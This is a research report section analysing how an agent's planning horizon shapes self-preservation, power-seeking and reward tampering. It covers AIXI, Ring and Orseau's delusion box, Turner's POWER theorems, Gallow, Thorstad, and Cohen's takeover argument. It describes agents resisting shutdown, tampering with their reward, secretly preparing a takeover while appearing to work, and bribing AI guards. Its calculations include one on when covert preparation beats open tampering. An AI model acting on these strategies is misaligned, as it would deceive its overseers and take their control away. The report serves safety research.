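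*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Ring and Orseau, lets the environment change the agent's code as well as read it. It defines a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise, and argues that in a simple case the best possible reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like a survival agent. In this case, the agent can set its own reward signal to the maximum, and the only possible change to its code is replacement by a simpleton that always receives zero reward. The agent gets full reward if and only if its code is intact, so its only remaining task is to preserve that code.

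The two agents match only if they have the same horizon. Ring and Orseau give both a moving window of m steps. The reward-seeker therefore plans to protect its code only for the next m steps, but the window moves with it, so its incentive to survive is as strong at step 1,000 as at step 1.

The other agents protect themselves for different reasons:

- The goal-seeker may first look for a safe state, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. This agent has a fairly short horizon, since the weight of reaching its goal halves with each step of delay.
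- The prediction-seeker also does best to keep its code, because otherwise it would face a complex environment that it could no longer predict well.
- The knowledge-seeker tries to survive too, since it has to go on choosing actions intelligently in order to learn. It doesn't turn into a pure survival agent, because having intact code doesn't by itself teach it anything.

Ring and Orseau present most of this as informal argument, and the match between the reward-seeker and the survival agent rests on a special case. Still, four quite different objectives lead to some form of self-preservation. Self-preservation can be counterproductive even for the survival agent. If it comes to believe that an action would delete its code for one step, it may never try that action again, and so never find out that the action has become harmless.

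Whether an agent protects its code also depends on how it evaluates changes to itself. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences and judges them by the agent's current utility function. Harmless here means that the agent won't change its own goals to something easier to achieve. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) cites this work and the paper on mortality for the result that agents can avoid harming themselves if they modify themselves directly and with predictable effects. It treats changes caused by actions in the environment as a separate, harder problem. A hard horizon limits the protection in both cases, because the agent gives no weight to damage that lowers reward only after H steps.

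### Can AIXI represent its own end?

AIXI's formula places the agent outside its environment, so it may not be able to understand shutdown. The Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who claims that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head just to see what happens. In his view, AIXI can't conceive that anything in the outside world could alter its computations. If he is right, a long horizon won't make AIXI protect itself, because it expects to go on choosing actions whatever happens to its hardware.

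*The Problem with AIXI* discusses Hutter's proposal that a human could watch AIXI and lower its reward when it starts to lift the anvil. This might well teach it to leave anvils alone. The objection in the piece is that AIXI would remain confident that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories, even with a sensor pointed at where they are stored. The human would then have to train it to avoid each danger separately.

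Some defenders of AIXI reply that any learner, including a human, can make a fatal mistake before it has learned that something is dangerous. They add that Yudkowsky's argument shows at most that AIXI might fail to protect itself, not that it would destroy itself. AIXI could learn a great deal about the computer it runs on, including that its rewards depend on that computer. If it predicted that smashing the computer would lead to a black camera image and zero reward forever, it would avoid the anvil, whether or not it understood that the computer was itself.

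The work of Martin and colleagues strengthens this reply, because a program that stops printing gives AIXI a way to represent having no more experiences. But it also exposes a weakness, because a program that stops when someone presses the off switch and one that goes on printing ordinary rewards can both fit everything AIXI has seen so far. If nobody has ever pressed the switch and no other evidence separates the two programs, whether AIXI expects the switch to end its experiences depends on which program is shorter.

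Another approach is to include the agent's actions in the model. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, a version of AIXI that tries to explain its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. The process that generates those actions is outside the agent's class of hypotheses, so useful guarantees about learning them are hard to find. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that joint AIXI was meant to illustrate these failures, not to solve them, and constructs a different agent whose hypotheses can include agents like itself.

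In their work on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter also question whether missing probability means death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. It could equally mean that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions, which leaves the agent ignorant of what comes next. The agent would then consider every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures, and could judge each policy by the distribution that gives it the lowest value.

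If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst future is an endless run of zeros. The agent then assigns every policy the same value as before, but because it is pessimistic instead of because it expects to die. For other reward ranges, the two readings give different values. Suppose again that the agent chooses between a safe reward of 1 and a risky reward of 2. It can never receive less than 1 per step, so the worst that can follow the missing output is a reward of 1 forever. Under Wyeth and Hutter's definition, the risky policy is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, and the agent prefers it to the safe policy. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst future is −1 forever, and the agent no longer has any reason to seek its own death. The suicidal agent, and the tripwire built on it, therefore depend on reading the shortfall as death.

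Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. They also mention normalization as an alternative, which ignores hypotheses that make no prediction and scales up the rest until they sum to 1. The table shows what each treatment implies for an action that might lead to missing output, all else being equal.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
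|---|---|---|
| Death, with zero reward afterwards | avoids the action | seeks the action |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | avoids the action | avoids the action |
| Normalization | indifferent | indifferent |

Under normalization, even an agent with a very long horizon has no reason to prevent a shutdown that its hypotheses represent only as missing output. It would still resist a shutdown that it expects to experience as a long run of low rewards.

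## Does a longer horizon make an agent gather resources and keep its options open?

An agent loses all its options if someone switches it off for good, and it can lose them more gradually by running out of money or committing itself to a course of action it can't reverse. Testing Bostrom's convergence thesis mathematically requires a way to say what most goals would lead an agent to do. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed what they describe as the first formal theory of this kind. Some of their results hold for every discount factor γ, but those most relevant to shutdown hold only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

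### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes that have a finite number of states. In such a process the agent always knows which state it is in, its action fixes the probabilities of the next state, and each state has its own reward. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, where a goal is a reward function, meaning an assignment of rewards to states. To measure the power of a state s, they pick a reward function at random, work out how much reward a perfect planner could collect from s onwards, and average the result over all the reward functions they might have picked:

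```
POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

R(s)  = reward of the current state
V*    = highest discounted total reward obtainable from s under R
E     = average over the random choice of R
```

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't affect the reward of the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stops it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

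Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A permanent off state then has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. Neither value depends on γ.

A longer horizon can even lower a state's POWER. In one example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can visit a second state but must return to the first after each visit. The first state's POWER falls from 2/3 for γ near 0 to 7/12 for γ near 1. A short-sighted agent cares mostly about the next step, which it can spend in the better state, whereas a patient agent also counts any later steps it must spend in the worse one.

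Patience also makes reversible steps less important. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A patient agent therefore loses almost no POWER by taking a step it can undo, so a step matters to it mainly if it is irreversible.

### Which results hold at every discount factor?

How much POWER a state has depends on which reward functions are likely. If the only possible reward function rewards the agent for being off, the off state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results about most ways of assigning rewards. For any reward function, they consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. One action "tends to be optimal" compared with another if it is optimal under at least as many of these reassignments.

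The main condition is a symmetry. Suppose that the agent can go left or right and can't cross from one side to the other. Suppose also that the right side contains a copy of the left, in the sense that swapping the labels of some states in pairs turns every course the agent could follow on the left into one it could follow on the right, with the same timing. If a reward function favours going left, swapping the rewards in the same way produces one that favours going right, so the reward functions that favour left can never be a majority. Under this condition, going right tends to be optimal and tends to lead to more POWER, for every γ from 0 to 1.

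The horizon can still matter, because the result allows for a tie. Turner and colleagues rule out a tie only if γ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the right side offers some worthwhile course of action that the copy lacks. At γ = 0, only the next state's reward counts, so if all rewards come from the same distribution, the agent is as likely to go left as right, however many options lie beyond. They also acknowledge that the symmetry condition is hard to satisfy.

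A second group of results concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to the limit as γ approaches 1. The rewards on the way to a destination and the time it takes to get there don't affect this average, so the right side only has to offer more places, or repeating cycles of places, where the agent could settle down. Many more environments meet this weaker condition.

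It follows that the agent tends not to settle in any one state if it could settle in others. It may still pass through that state, just as a robot can cross a spot without idling there forever. But an agent can't pass through a permanent off state, so it tends to avoid that state altogether. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where the player can reach thousands of other outcomes by staying alive. They prove that avoiding the off state is optimal for at least half of the reassignments of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to three-quarters in a toy environment, and suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

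None of these theorems is directly about resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture, as an extrapolation, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1. They prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER in the limit also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave proving the same for how often an action is optimal to future work.

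Gaining power isn't always optimal, even for very patient agents. In one counterexample, an agent that goes north can still reach three final states, while one that goes northeast can reach only two of them. Going north leads to more POWER (3/4 compared with 2/3), but going northeast is optimal with probability 2/3 because north is a detour for most reward functions.

### A worked example

This original model illustrates how the horizon and the number of options together affect an agent's choice. The agent has two actions. One leads to a permanent off state, and the other leads to a hub, where the agent spends one step before choosing among k permanent states. All rewards, including the off state's, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent knows them from the start.

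```
Go to the hub if   (1−γ) · h + γ · M  >  r_off

h = reward in the hub,  M = highest reward among the k permanent states

Probability that the hub is optimal = (1−γ)/2 + γ · k/(k+1)
```

The second formula follows from the first. Because r_off is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below any number in that range equals that number. The probability is therefore the average of the left-hand side, and the largest of k random numbers between 0 and 1 is k/(k+1) on average.

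For k = 3, the hub is optimal with probability 0.5 at γ = 0 and 0.725 at γ = 0.9, approaching 0.75 as γ approaches 1. If the agent must pass through n such states before it can choose, γ^n replaces γ. With a hard horizon H, the replacement for γ is instead (H−n)/H, or 0 if H ≤ n.

| Agent | Choice 1 step away | Choice 10 steps away | Choice 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 62.5% | just over 50% | just over 50% |
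| γ = 0.9 | 72.5% | 58.7% | just over 50% |
| γ = 0.99 | 74.8% | 72.6% | 59.2% |
| γ = 0.999 | 75.0% | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| H = 50 | 74.5% | 70.0% | exactly 50% |

A short horizon reduces the probability of going to the hub to 50% rather than zero, because the short-sighted agent ignores options instead of avoiding them. It goes to the hub whenever the rewards on the way happen to be better.

More options can't make up for a short horizon. With 999,999 permanent states to choose from, an agent with γ close to 1 prefers the off state for about one reward function in a million, but an agent with γ = 0.5 prefers it for a quarter of reward functions.

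The theorem that covers every γ doesn't apply to this example because the agent can settle in the off state one step sooner than anywhere else. If the agent could also stay in the hub, the theorem's condition would hold, and for k = 3 the probability would be 0.5 + 0.3γ.

### How much security is enough?

An agent that would gain little from more reward can still lose the reward it already receives. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, who researches how advanced artificial agents would behave, argues that such an agent always benefits from more security. He says it would raise its probability of receiving maximal reward for the next million years from 1−10⁻⁶ to 1−10⁻⁷ if it could. When the interviewer suggests that the agent might settle for more modest precautions, Cohen asks what would happen if a comet came. He expects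 the agent to use all the energy it can get to protect its reward, including energy that people need to grow food.

The improvement in Cohen's example is 9×10⁻⁷. If the agent gets a reward of 1 per step while it is secure and nothing otherwise, the value of the improvement is 9×10⁻⁷ times the number of steps that count. That is 900 steps of reward over 10⁹ steps, but only 0.00009 over 100 steps. For a geometric discounter, the number of steps that count is the time-scale, so γ would have to be 1−10⁻⁹ for the improvement to be worth 900.

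Each tenfold reduction in risk is worth a tenth as much as the previous one, so whether the agent ever stops reducing risk depends on how much reward it gives up each time. If each reduction requires giving up one step's reward, the agent stops when the risk is roughly one divided by the number of steps it counts, which is 1% for 100 steps and one in a billion for 10⁹ steps.

If extra security doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the agent has no reason to stop adding more. Cohen points out that people see using energy as a drawback, but that it is unclear how a designer would make an agent do the same. A short-sighted agent would also take resources that made its next few rewards more secure, if taking them didn't reduce its reward.

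Precautions can carry their own risks, which limits how much security an agent will seek at any horizon. An action that lowers the risk by 9×10⁻⁷ isn't worth taking if it has a 10⁻⁶ chance of ending the agent's reward. Cohen makes the related point that an agent almost certain of lasting reward has less reason to try things nobody has done before. This would discourage reckless expansion, but not slow and well-tested expansion.

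Cohen accepts that a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't behave this way. An agent that counts only the next five rewards has no reason to build a defence against a comet that will arrive in a thousand years.

### Do random goals favour power?

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis on a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. How much Sia likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes any other, and each outcome is equally likely to be one she likes. Gallow finds that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, even if only one involves taking over the world.

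Biases appear when Sia has more than two acts to choose from or when one choice leads to others. She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many simple cases she is more likely to preserve her desires, and she tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement, and concludes that the biases he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

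In Gallow's main example of keeping options open, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. She will probably wait, because the first prize is unlikely to be better than every later one. Gallow doesn't discount the later prizes, and discounting can reverse the result. In a variation constructed for this report, there are 100 daily prizes, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1. Without discounting, Sia waits on the first day with probability 99%. With a daily γ of 0.99 this falls to about 88%, with 0.9 to 64%, and with 0.5 to 27%. In the hub example, the agent received rewards on the way, so a short horizon only made it indifferent to options. Here waiting brings no reward, so a short-sighted agent usually gives up its options to take a prize now.

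Gallow also distinguishes things that would be useful to have from things worth pursuing. He would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first.

A bias towards acts that might bring more choices can lead an agent to risk its life. Gallow imagines that Sia can either choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she will probably play, because playing can lead to many more choices.

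One objection to Gallow is that early control makes so many later plans possible that the best plan will usually begin with it, even if any two plans are equally likely to be preferred. Gallow replied in an online discussion that there are two opposing biases. More plans begin with gaining control, but their results are also less predictable, and Sia is biased against leaving things to chance. He said he had no idea which bias was stronger.

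A second objection is to the assumption that Sia values each outcome independently. Someone who likes one prize will often like ten of the same prize more, but with independent desires, whether Sia prefers ten to one is a matter of chance. Unlike Sia, an agent that adds up rewards always prefers a future with reward at every step to the same future with some rewards missing, so anything that makes reward more frequent or more secure is useful to it.

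### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, asks how much these theorems add to the case that AI threatens humanity's survival. He separates three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He uses himself as an example. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs the third claim, and that Turner and colleagues' theorems concern only options and shutdown.

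Thorstad is right about what the theorems prove, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. But the bank example is less convincing for an agent like AIXI, which acts only to maximize reward. Harm to other people deters such an agent only if it lowers the agent's own reward within its horizon. Thorstad's complaint that the theorems describe agents without moral understanding or motivation is also less convincing here, because AIXI could predict human moral judgements accurately and still not act on them.

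Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds an argument against counting states. Suppose that designers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem for every γ implies that agents tend to go there. Either this is an easy solution to the problem, or a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

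A defender of the theorems could accept the second answer and count only outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about. Dreamland would then count as roughly one outcome, like the off state, while the rest of the world would still contain many. But the theorems don't include a rule for grouping similar states, so this defence needs a further argument about what agents are likely to value.

Thorstad also argues that we learn little about how an actual agent will behave by reassigning its rewards. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe a robber, but it wouldn't show that he could easily have become one. On his view, an agent's likely behavior depends on which reward functions designers and training are likely to produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward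 functions, but suggest that it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that anyone who claims this difficulty exists has to argue for it rather than assume it.

His account of the theorems also understates the role of the horizon. For simplicity, he leaves out the result for undiscounted rewards. He uses the theorem that covers every γ to conclude that agents tend to avoid the off state. In the environment he borrows from Turner and colleagues, the agent can settle in the off state one step sooner than anywhere else, so that theorem's symmetry condition fails, as it does in the hub example. Turner and colleagues derive their conclusion about shutdown from the undiscounted result.

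### What the theorems imply for AIXI

AIXI's reward is always the number that arrives through its reward channel, and its reward function is not drawn at random. AIXI is uncertain about how its environment produces that number. One could treat each reassignment of rewards as a different possible environment, but AIXI favours environments with shorter programs and discards any that contradict its past rewards. It can therefore assign a small total probability to a majority of the reassignments.

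The theorems also assume that the world is finite and that the agent sees its complete state. But AIXI sees only its observations, and its environment may have infinitely many states. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalize, but they list partial observability as an open problem.

Counting options is the wrong way to predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown. The hub example gives the off state a random reward, but AIXI treats death as having a reward of exactly zero. It therefore prefers the hub if all its other rewards are positive and the off state if they are all negative, regardless of the number of options or the horizon.

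POWER is more useful as a measure of what options are worth to an agent that doesn't yet know which one is best. Suppose that AIXI can commit itself now to one permanent state or keep three open, and that its beliefs make all their rewards independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It will learn the rewards before it has to choose, n steps from now, and expects 0.5 per step until then. Committing now brings 0.5 per step on average, while choosing later brings 0.75 per step from then on. Keeping the options open is therefore worth:

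```
0.25 · γ^n / (1−γ)   units of reward
```

If the choice is one step away, an agent would give up as much as 0.25 units of reward to keep its options at γ = 0.5, 2.25 at γ = 0.9 and 24.75 at γ = 0.99. If the choice is 100 steps away, it would give up about 9 units at γ = 0.99 but only 0.00007 at γ = 0.9. The probabilities in the table above never exceed 75% for three options, but the amount of reward an agent would give up for them grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If AIXI expected to learn nothing about the rewards before choosing, the extra options would be worth nothing to it at any horizon.

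AIXI also has to know how to use its options. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two states. From the first, the agent can easily reach two outcomes. From the second, it can reach three, but two of them each require finding one particular action among an astronomical number. A planner that knows the environment has more POWER in the second state. An agent that is still learning will probably never find those two actions, so the first state gives it more control in practice.

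The fixed reward channel supports a more direct argument for convergence. Whether people reward AIXI for playing chess or for curing diseases, the reward has to reach it through the same physical equipment. If AIXI believes this, every task gives it a reason to keep that equipment working and supplied with energy. This argument doesn't depend on randomly drawn goals, so Thorstad's and Gallow's objections to them don't affect it. As in Cohen's example, the reason gets stronger as the horizon gets longer. If the equipment has a one-in-a-million chance of failing permanently at the start, removing that risk is worth at most 0.0001 units of reward to an agent that counts 100 steps, and at most 1,000 units to one that counts a billion.

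## How far ahead must an agent look before it tampers with its own reward?

An agent that controls the equipment delivering its reward can get that reward without doing its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes intended rewards, which would lead an agent to do the task its designers have in mind, from observed rewards, which the agent actually receives. An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process that produces the observed rewards, so that they no longer correspond to the intended ones. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score.

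Everitt and colleagues draw cause and effect as arrows in a diagram. An agent can have an instrumental incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. A hard cut-off on the horizon removes later rewards from the diagram, but if tampering raises the next reward, the path from tampering to that reward remains at any horizon.

An agent needs less foresight to tamper with its reward if tampering raises that reward sooner. The agent may first have to learn that tampering works and then stop people from undoing it, which would delay the gain.

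### Where does the reward come from?

Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne made a detailed case that advanced agents would tamper with their own reward in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In his Hear This Idea interview, Cohen begins the argument with a thought experiment that assumes away the problem of measuring what people want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1, which is how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the world, so it has to learn what makes the number go up.

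Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The distal hypothesis is that its reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. (There are others, such as the number sent down the wire to the agent's computer.) These two predict different rewards only if something comes between the box and the camera, such as a piece of paper with a different number on it.

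Cohen's argument rests on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do. Cohen imagines an agent that plays each of a series of video games 50 times. To do well, it must use the first few rounds of each game to work out what earns reward.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.
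3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal hypothesis as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. Some course of action would give it enough power to secure control of its reward, and it can find that course of action.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

Given the first four assumptions, the agent runs a test such as holding up the paper. Its reward depends on the paper, so it rejects the distal hypothesis. The best way to maximize the number the camera records is then to take control of the world and use all available resources to protect the camera's view. The last two assumptions imply that the agent can do this and that people can't stop it.

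The box is perfectly accurate, so a better measure of human welfare wouldn't help. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. If the agent were certain of the distal hypothesis, it would try to make the world better, although Cohen notes that this could still involve seeking power.

Whether the third assumption holds depends on the task. Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program, because "I am rewarded for winning at chess" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates chess positions. An agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers for its task has to add very little to represent the proximal hypothesis.

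An interviewer suggests holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replies that a slightly longer proximal hypothesis would also fit the new data, namely that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button that cancels it. He thinks it's worth investigating whether designers could complicate the proximal hypothesis in this way so much that the agent would ignore it.

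### When is a test worth what it costs?

The horizon matters to the second, fourth and fifth assumptions. Cohen says an agent that counts only its next five rewards clearly shouldn't bother with a test if one hypothesis is a billion times as likely as the other. He grants that a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't behave as the argument predicts. The assumption that the agent gives up little by testing fails in this case because an experiment takes up more of the time the agent cares about.

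How long a horizon is long enough? A small original model gives a rough answer. Suppose that a test costs c units of reward and the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability p. If that hypothesis is true, the agent can use the result to gain an extra g at each of the H steps it still counts. If it is false, the result is of no use. Then:

```
The test pays if  p · g · H > c,  so  H > c/(p · g).

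Geometric discounting: replace H by γ/(1−γ), the time-scale minus 1.
```

With p = 0.1, g = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the agent runs the test if H exceeds 10. The next table keeps g at 0.5 and varies p and c. It also shows roughly how many bits longer the proximal program would have to be for AIXI to give it probability p, if these were the only two hypotheses.

| Probability of the proximal hypothesis | Extra program length | H must exceed, if c = 0.5 | H must exceed, if c = 0.01 |
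|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 bits | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 10 bits | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 30 bits | 10⁹ | 2×10⁷ |

Once the proximal hypothesis is unlikely, each extra bit in its program doubles the horizon at which AIXI would test it. If a training trick like the cancelling button added 10 bits, the required horizon would grow about a thousandfold. For the chess program, the proximal hypothesis might easily need 100 extra bits to describe the computer and its surroundings. Even a test that sacrificed only 0.01 reward would then require a horizon of about 2.5×10²⁸ steps.

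The top right entry is less comforting because an agent will run the test for the sake of a single later reward if the test sacrifices little reward and the proximal hypothesis is reasonably likely. Cohen's concession about myopic agents therefore holds only if tests sacrifice enough reward, and he thinks a brilliant agent can usually devise tests that sacrifice little. Some tests can even recover the reward they sacrifice. For example, an agent that holds up a paper with the number 1 on it gets full reward immediately if the proximal hypothesis is true, so the experiment is already an act of tampering.

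A takeover is slower. If the agent needs another d steps after the test to take control, and gains nothing until then, H − d replaces H in the condition. With d = 1,000 and the numbers from the first example, a hard horizon must exceed 1,010 steps. A geometric discounter needs a time-scale of only about 296 steps if it gives up no reward in the meantime. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world if it cares only about the next hour's rewards, as long as it can't tamper with the clock that ends the hour.

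As with other routes to control, the risk of being caught can outweigh the benefit at any horizon. If the test has probability q of getting the agent switched off for good, and the agent would then lose r per later step, the test is never worthwhile when q · r is at least p · g.

### Tampering that pays immediately

Foresight plays almost no part in the model of tampering by Ring and Orseau, whose survival agent appeared earlier. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its inputs before it receives them. One part of each action affects the world as usual, and the other is a program that the box applies to the inputs that come back. The box initially leaves the inputs unchanged. A reward-seeking agent can program it to replace every reward with 1 and leave all other information intact, so the agent can still observe its surroundings.

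Ring and Orseau compare the least the agent can expect from using the box with the most it can expect from leaving it alone. P is the agent's probability that its environment contains such a box, and r̄ is its expected reward per step without using it:

```
Use the box:       at least  P · 1
Leave it alone:    at most   P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1

The agent uses the box, at the latest, when  P > 1/(2 − r̄).
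```

The agent will use the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists if r̄ = 0.5, or 99% sure if r̄ = 0.99. These thresholds are conservative because the comparison assumes that, if there is no box, the agent gets nothing for trying to use one and full reward for not trying.

The condition does not depend on the horizon. The box gives reward from the next step onwards, so the length of the agent's moving window multiplies both sides equally and cancels. This assumes that the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as necessary. The horizon can matter during that exploration, because an agent with a long horizon will give up more reward to look for a box, though a short-sighted one may still find it by accident.

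Impatience can even make tampering more attractive. For Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, each step of delay halves the value of success, so the agent uses the box if P exceeds 2^(o−l), where l is the number of steps that the real goal takes and o is the number of fake observations needed to imitate it. If the real goal takes 10 steps and the imitation takes 3, P only has to exceed 1/128. If each step of delay instead multiplied the value by 0.99, P would have to exceed about 0.93. The more patient agent has less reason to risk using the box because it loses little by taking the seven extra steps to the real goal.

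Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau compare, only the knowledge-seeker avoids constant use of the delusion box, because inputs that it has written itself can't teach it anything about the world outside the box. This agent isn't short-sighted, since it maximizes what it will know m steps from now. Its objective protects it from the box, regardless of its horizon.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) demonstrates a similar temptation in software. An approximation of AIXI explores a maze of tiles, looking for one that dispenses reward. Another tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward reads as the maximum, about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches for the dispenser as intended until the sensor-modifying tile comes within six steps, then heads straight for that tile. Afterwards it has no reason to do anything useful, since every action brings the maximum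 reward.

Steep discounting would hardly have deterred this agent. Suppose it could instead collect 100 units of reward at every step, and reaching the tile meant six steps without reward. At γ = 0.01, a reward of 10¹⁶ six steps away is worth 10,000 units now, so the agent goes to the tile. It would stay away only if γ were below about 0.005. If the tile could pay at most 1 unit per step and the agent already earned 0.5 per step, it would stay away at any γ below about 0.89.

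A five-step planning limit would also have kept the agent from seeing the tile at that moment, but not once the agent had wandered a step closer. The demonstration skips hypothesis testing, because the agent predicts what the tile will do before ever stepping on it.

Another experiment by Aslanides is relevant to that stage. He gave the agent a starting belief that the neighbouring tiles were probably traps, where it would lose 5 units of reward at every step forever. Waiting in the corner lost it only 1 per step. The agent never moved, so it never found out that it was wrong. An agent that expected similar losses from touching its reward equipment might never experiment with it, and a more patient agent would expect larger losses because it would count more of the steps spent in the trap.

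### Tampering now or waiting

Cohen argues that the agent has to take over the world because people would otherwise stop it from tampering. One of the interviewers asks why it wouldn't just set the right cell in its computer's memory to the maximum. Cohen answers that the agent would expect people to shut it down the next day, so even if it changed the memory cell, it would also have to secure the computer. This reason applies only to an agent that takes the next day's rewards into account.

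*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI that tampers with its reward to a trained bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but a grown grizzly that understands its own strength can take the fish out of the trainer's hand. Similarly, an AI system that understands its own training may realize that all its past successes coincided with a high number in a particular memory location. If it could write to that location itself, it could get the maximum reward at every step, even when it would have found no way to do what people asked.

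Bengio and colleagues add that such an agent would have to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking control. Until then, it might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion. They base this on the premise that training maximizes the sum of expected rewards from now until the end of time. But they also say that the sum modern agents maximize may be discounted, and if it is, it's no longer obvious that the agent should wait.

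Another original calculation shows what changes. An agent earns 0.5 per step at its task and can choose between two kinds of tampering:

- It can tamper openly. It then gets 1 per step for ten steps, after which people notice and switch it off for good.
- It can follow the part-time plan from earlier and secretly prepare to take control while it works, giving up 0.01 per step for 1,000 steps to get 1 per step forever.

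```
Average reward, weighted by the discount factor:

Do the task:         0.5
Tamper openly:       1 − γ^10
Prepare secretly:    0.49 · (1 − γ^1000) + γ^1000
```

| What the agent does | Time-scale (steps) | Moving window (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Tampers openly at once | below 15 | 10 or fewer |
| Does its task | 15 to 255 | 11 to 1,030 |
| Works while preparing to take control | above 255 | above 1,030 |

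As an agent's horizon lengthens, the incentive to tamper first disappears and then returns in a more dangerous form. A very short-sighted agent tampers because a shutdown ten steps away doesn't deter it. An agent with a medium horizon values future reward enough to be deterred by shutdown, but not enough to work toward a takeover. With a long horizon, the agent has an incentive to attempt one.

The width of the middle range depends on people as much as on the agent, because the lower boundary depends on how quickly they react to tampering. If they switched the agent off after one step of tampering, only agents with a time-scale below 2 would tamper openly. If they took 100 steps, every agent with a time-scale below about 145 would. The upper boundary depends on how much reward the agent loses by preparing in secret. If it lost none, the middle range would disappear for a geometric discounter.

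An agent with a window in the middle range always plans to tamper during the last ten steps of its window, when being switched off would not reduce the reward it counts. It never carries out this plan because the window keeps moving forward. If the end is fixed instead, an agent with exactly 500 steps left would do its task for 490 steps and then tamper for the last ten.

The horizon of other AI systems also matters if people use them as guards. Cohen doubts that somewhat advanced agents could keep a much more advanced one in check. The more advanced agent could offer them maximal reward forever if they let it take over, and he sees no reason for them to refuse. Guards with a short horizon would place little value on reward after the takeover, though the agent might be able to bribe them with something sooner.

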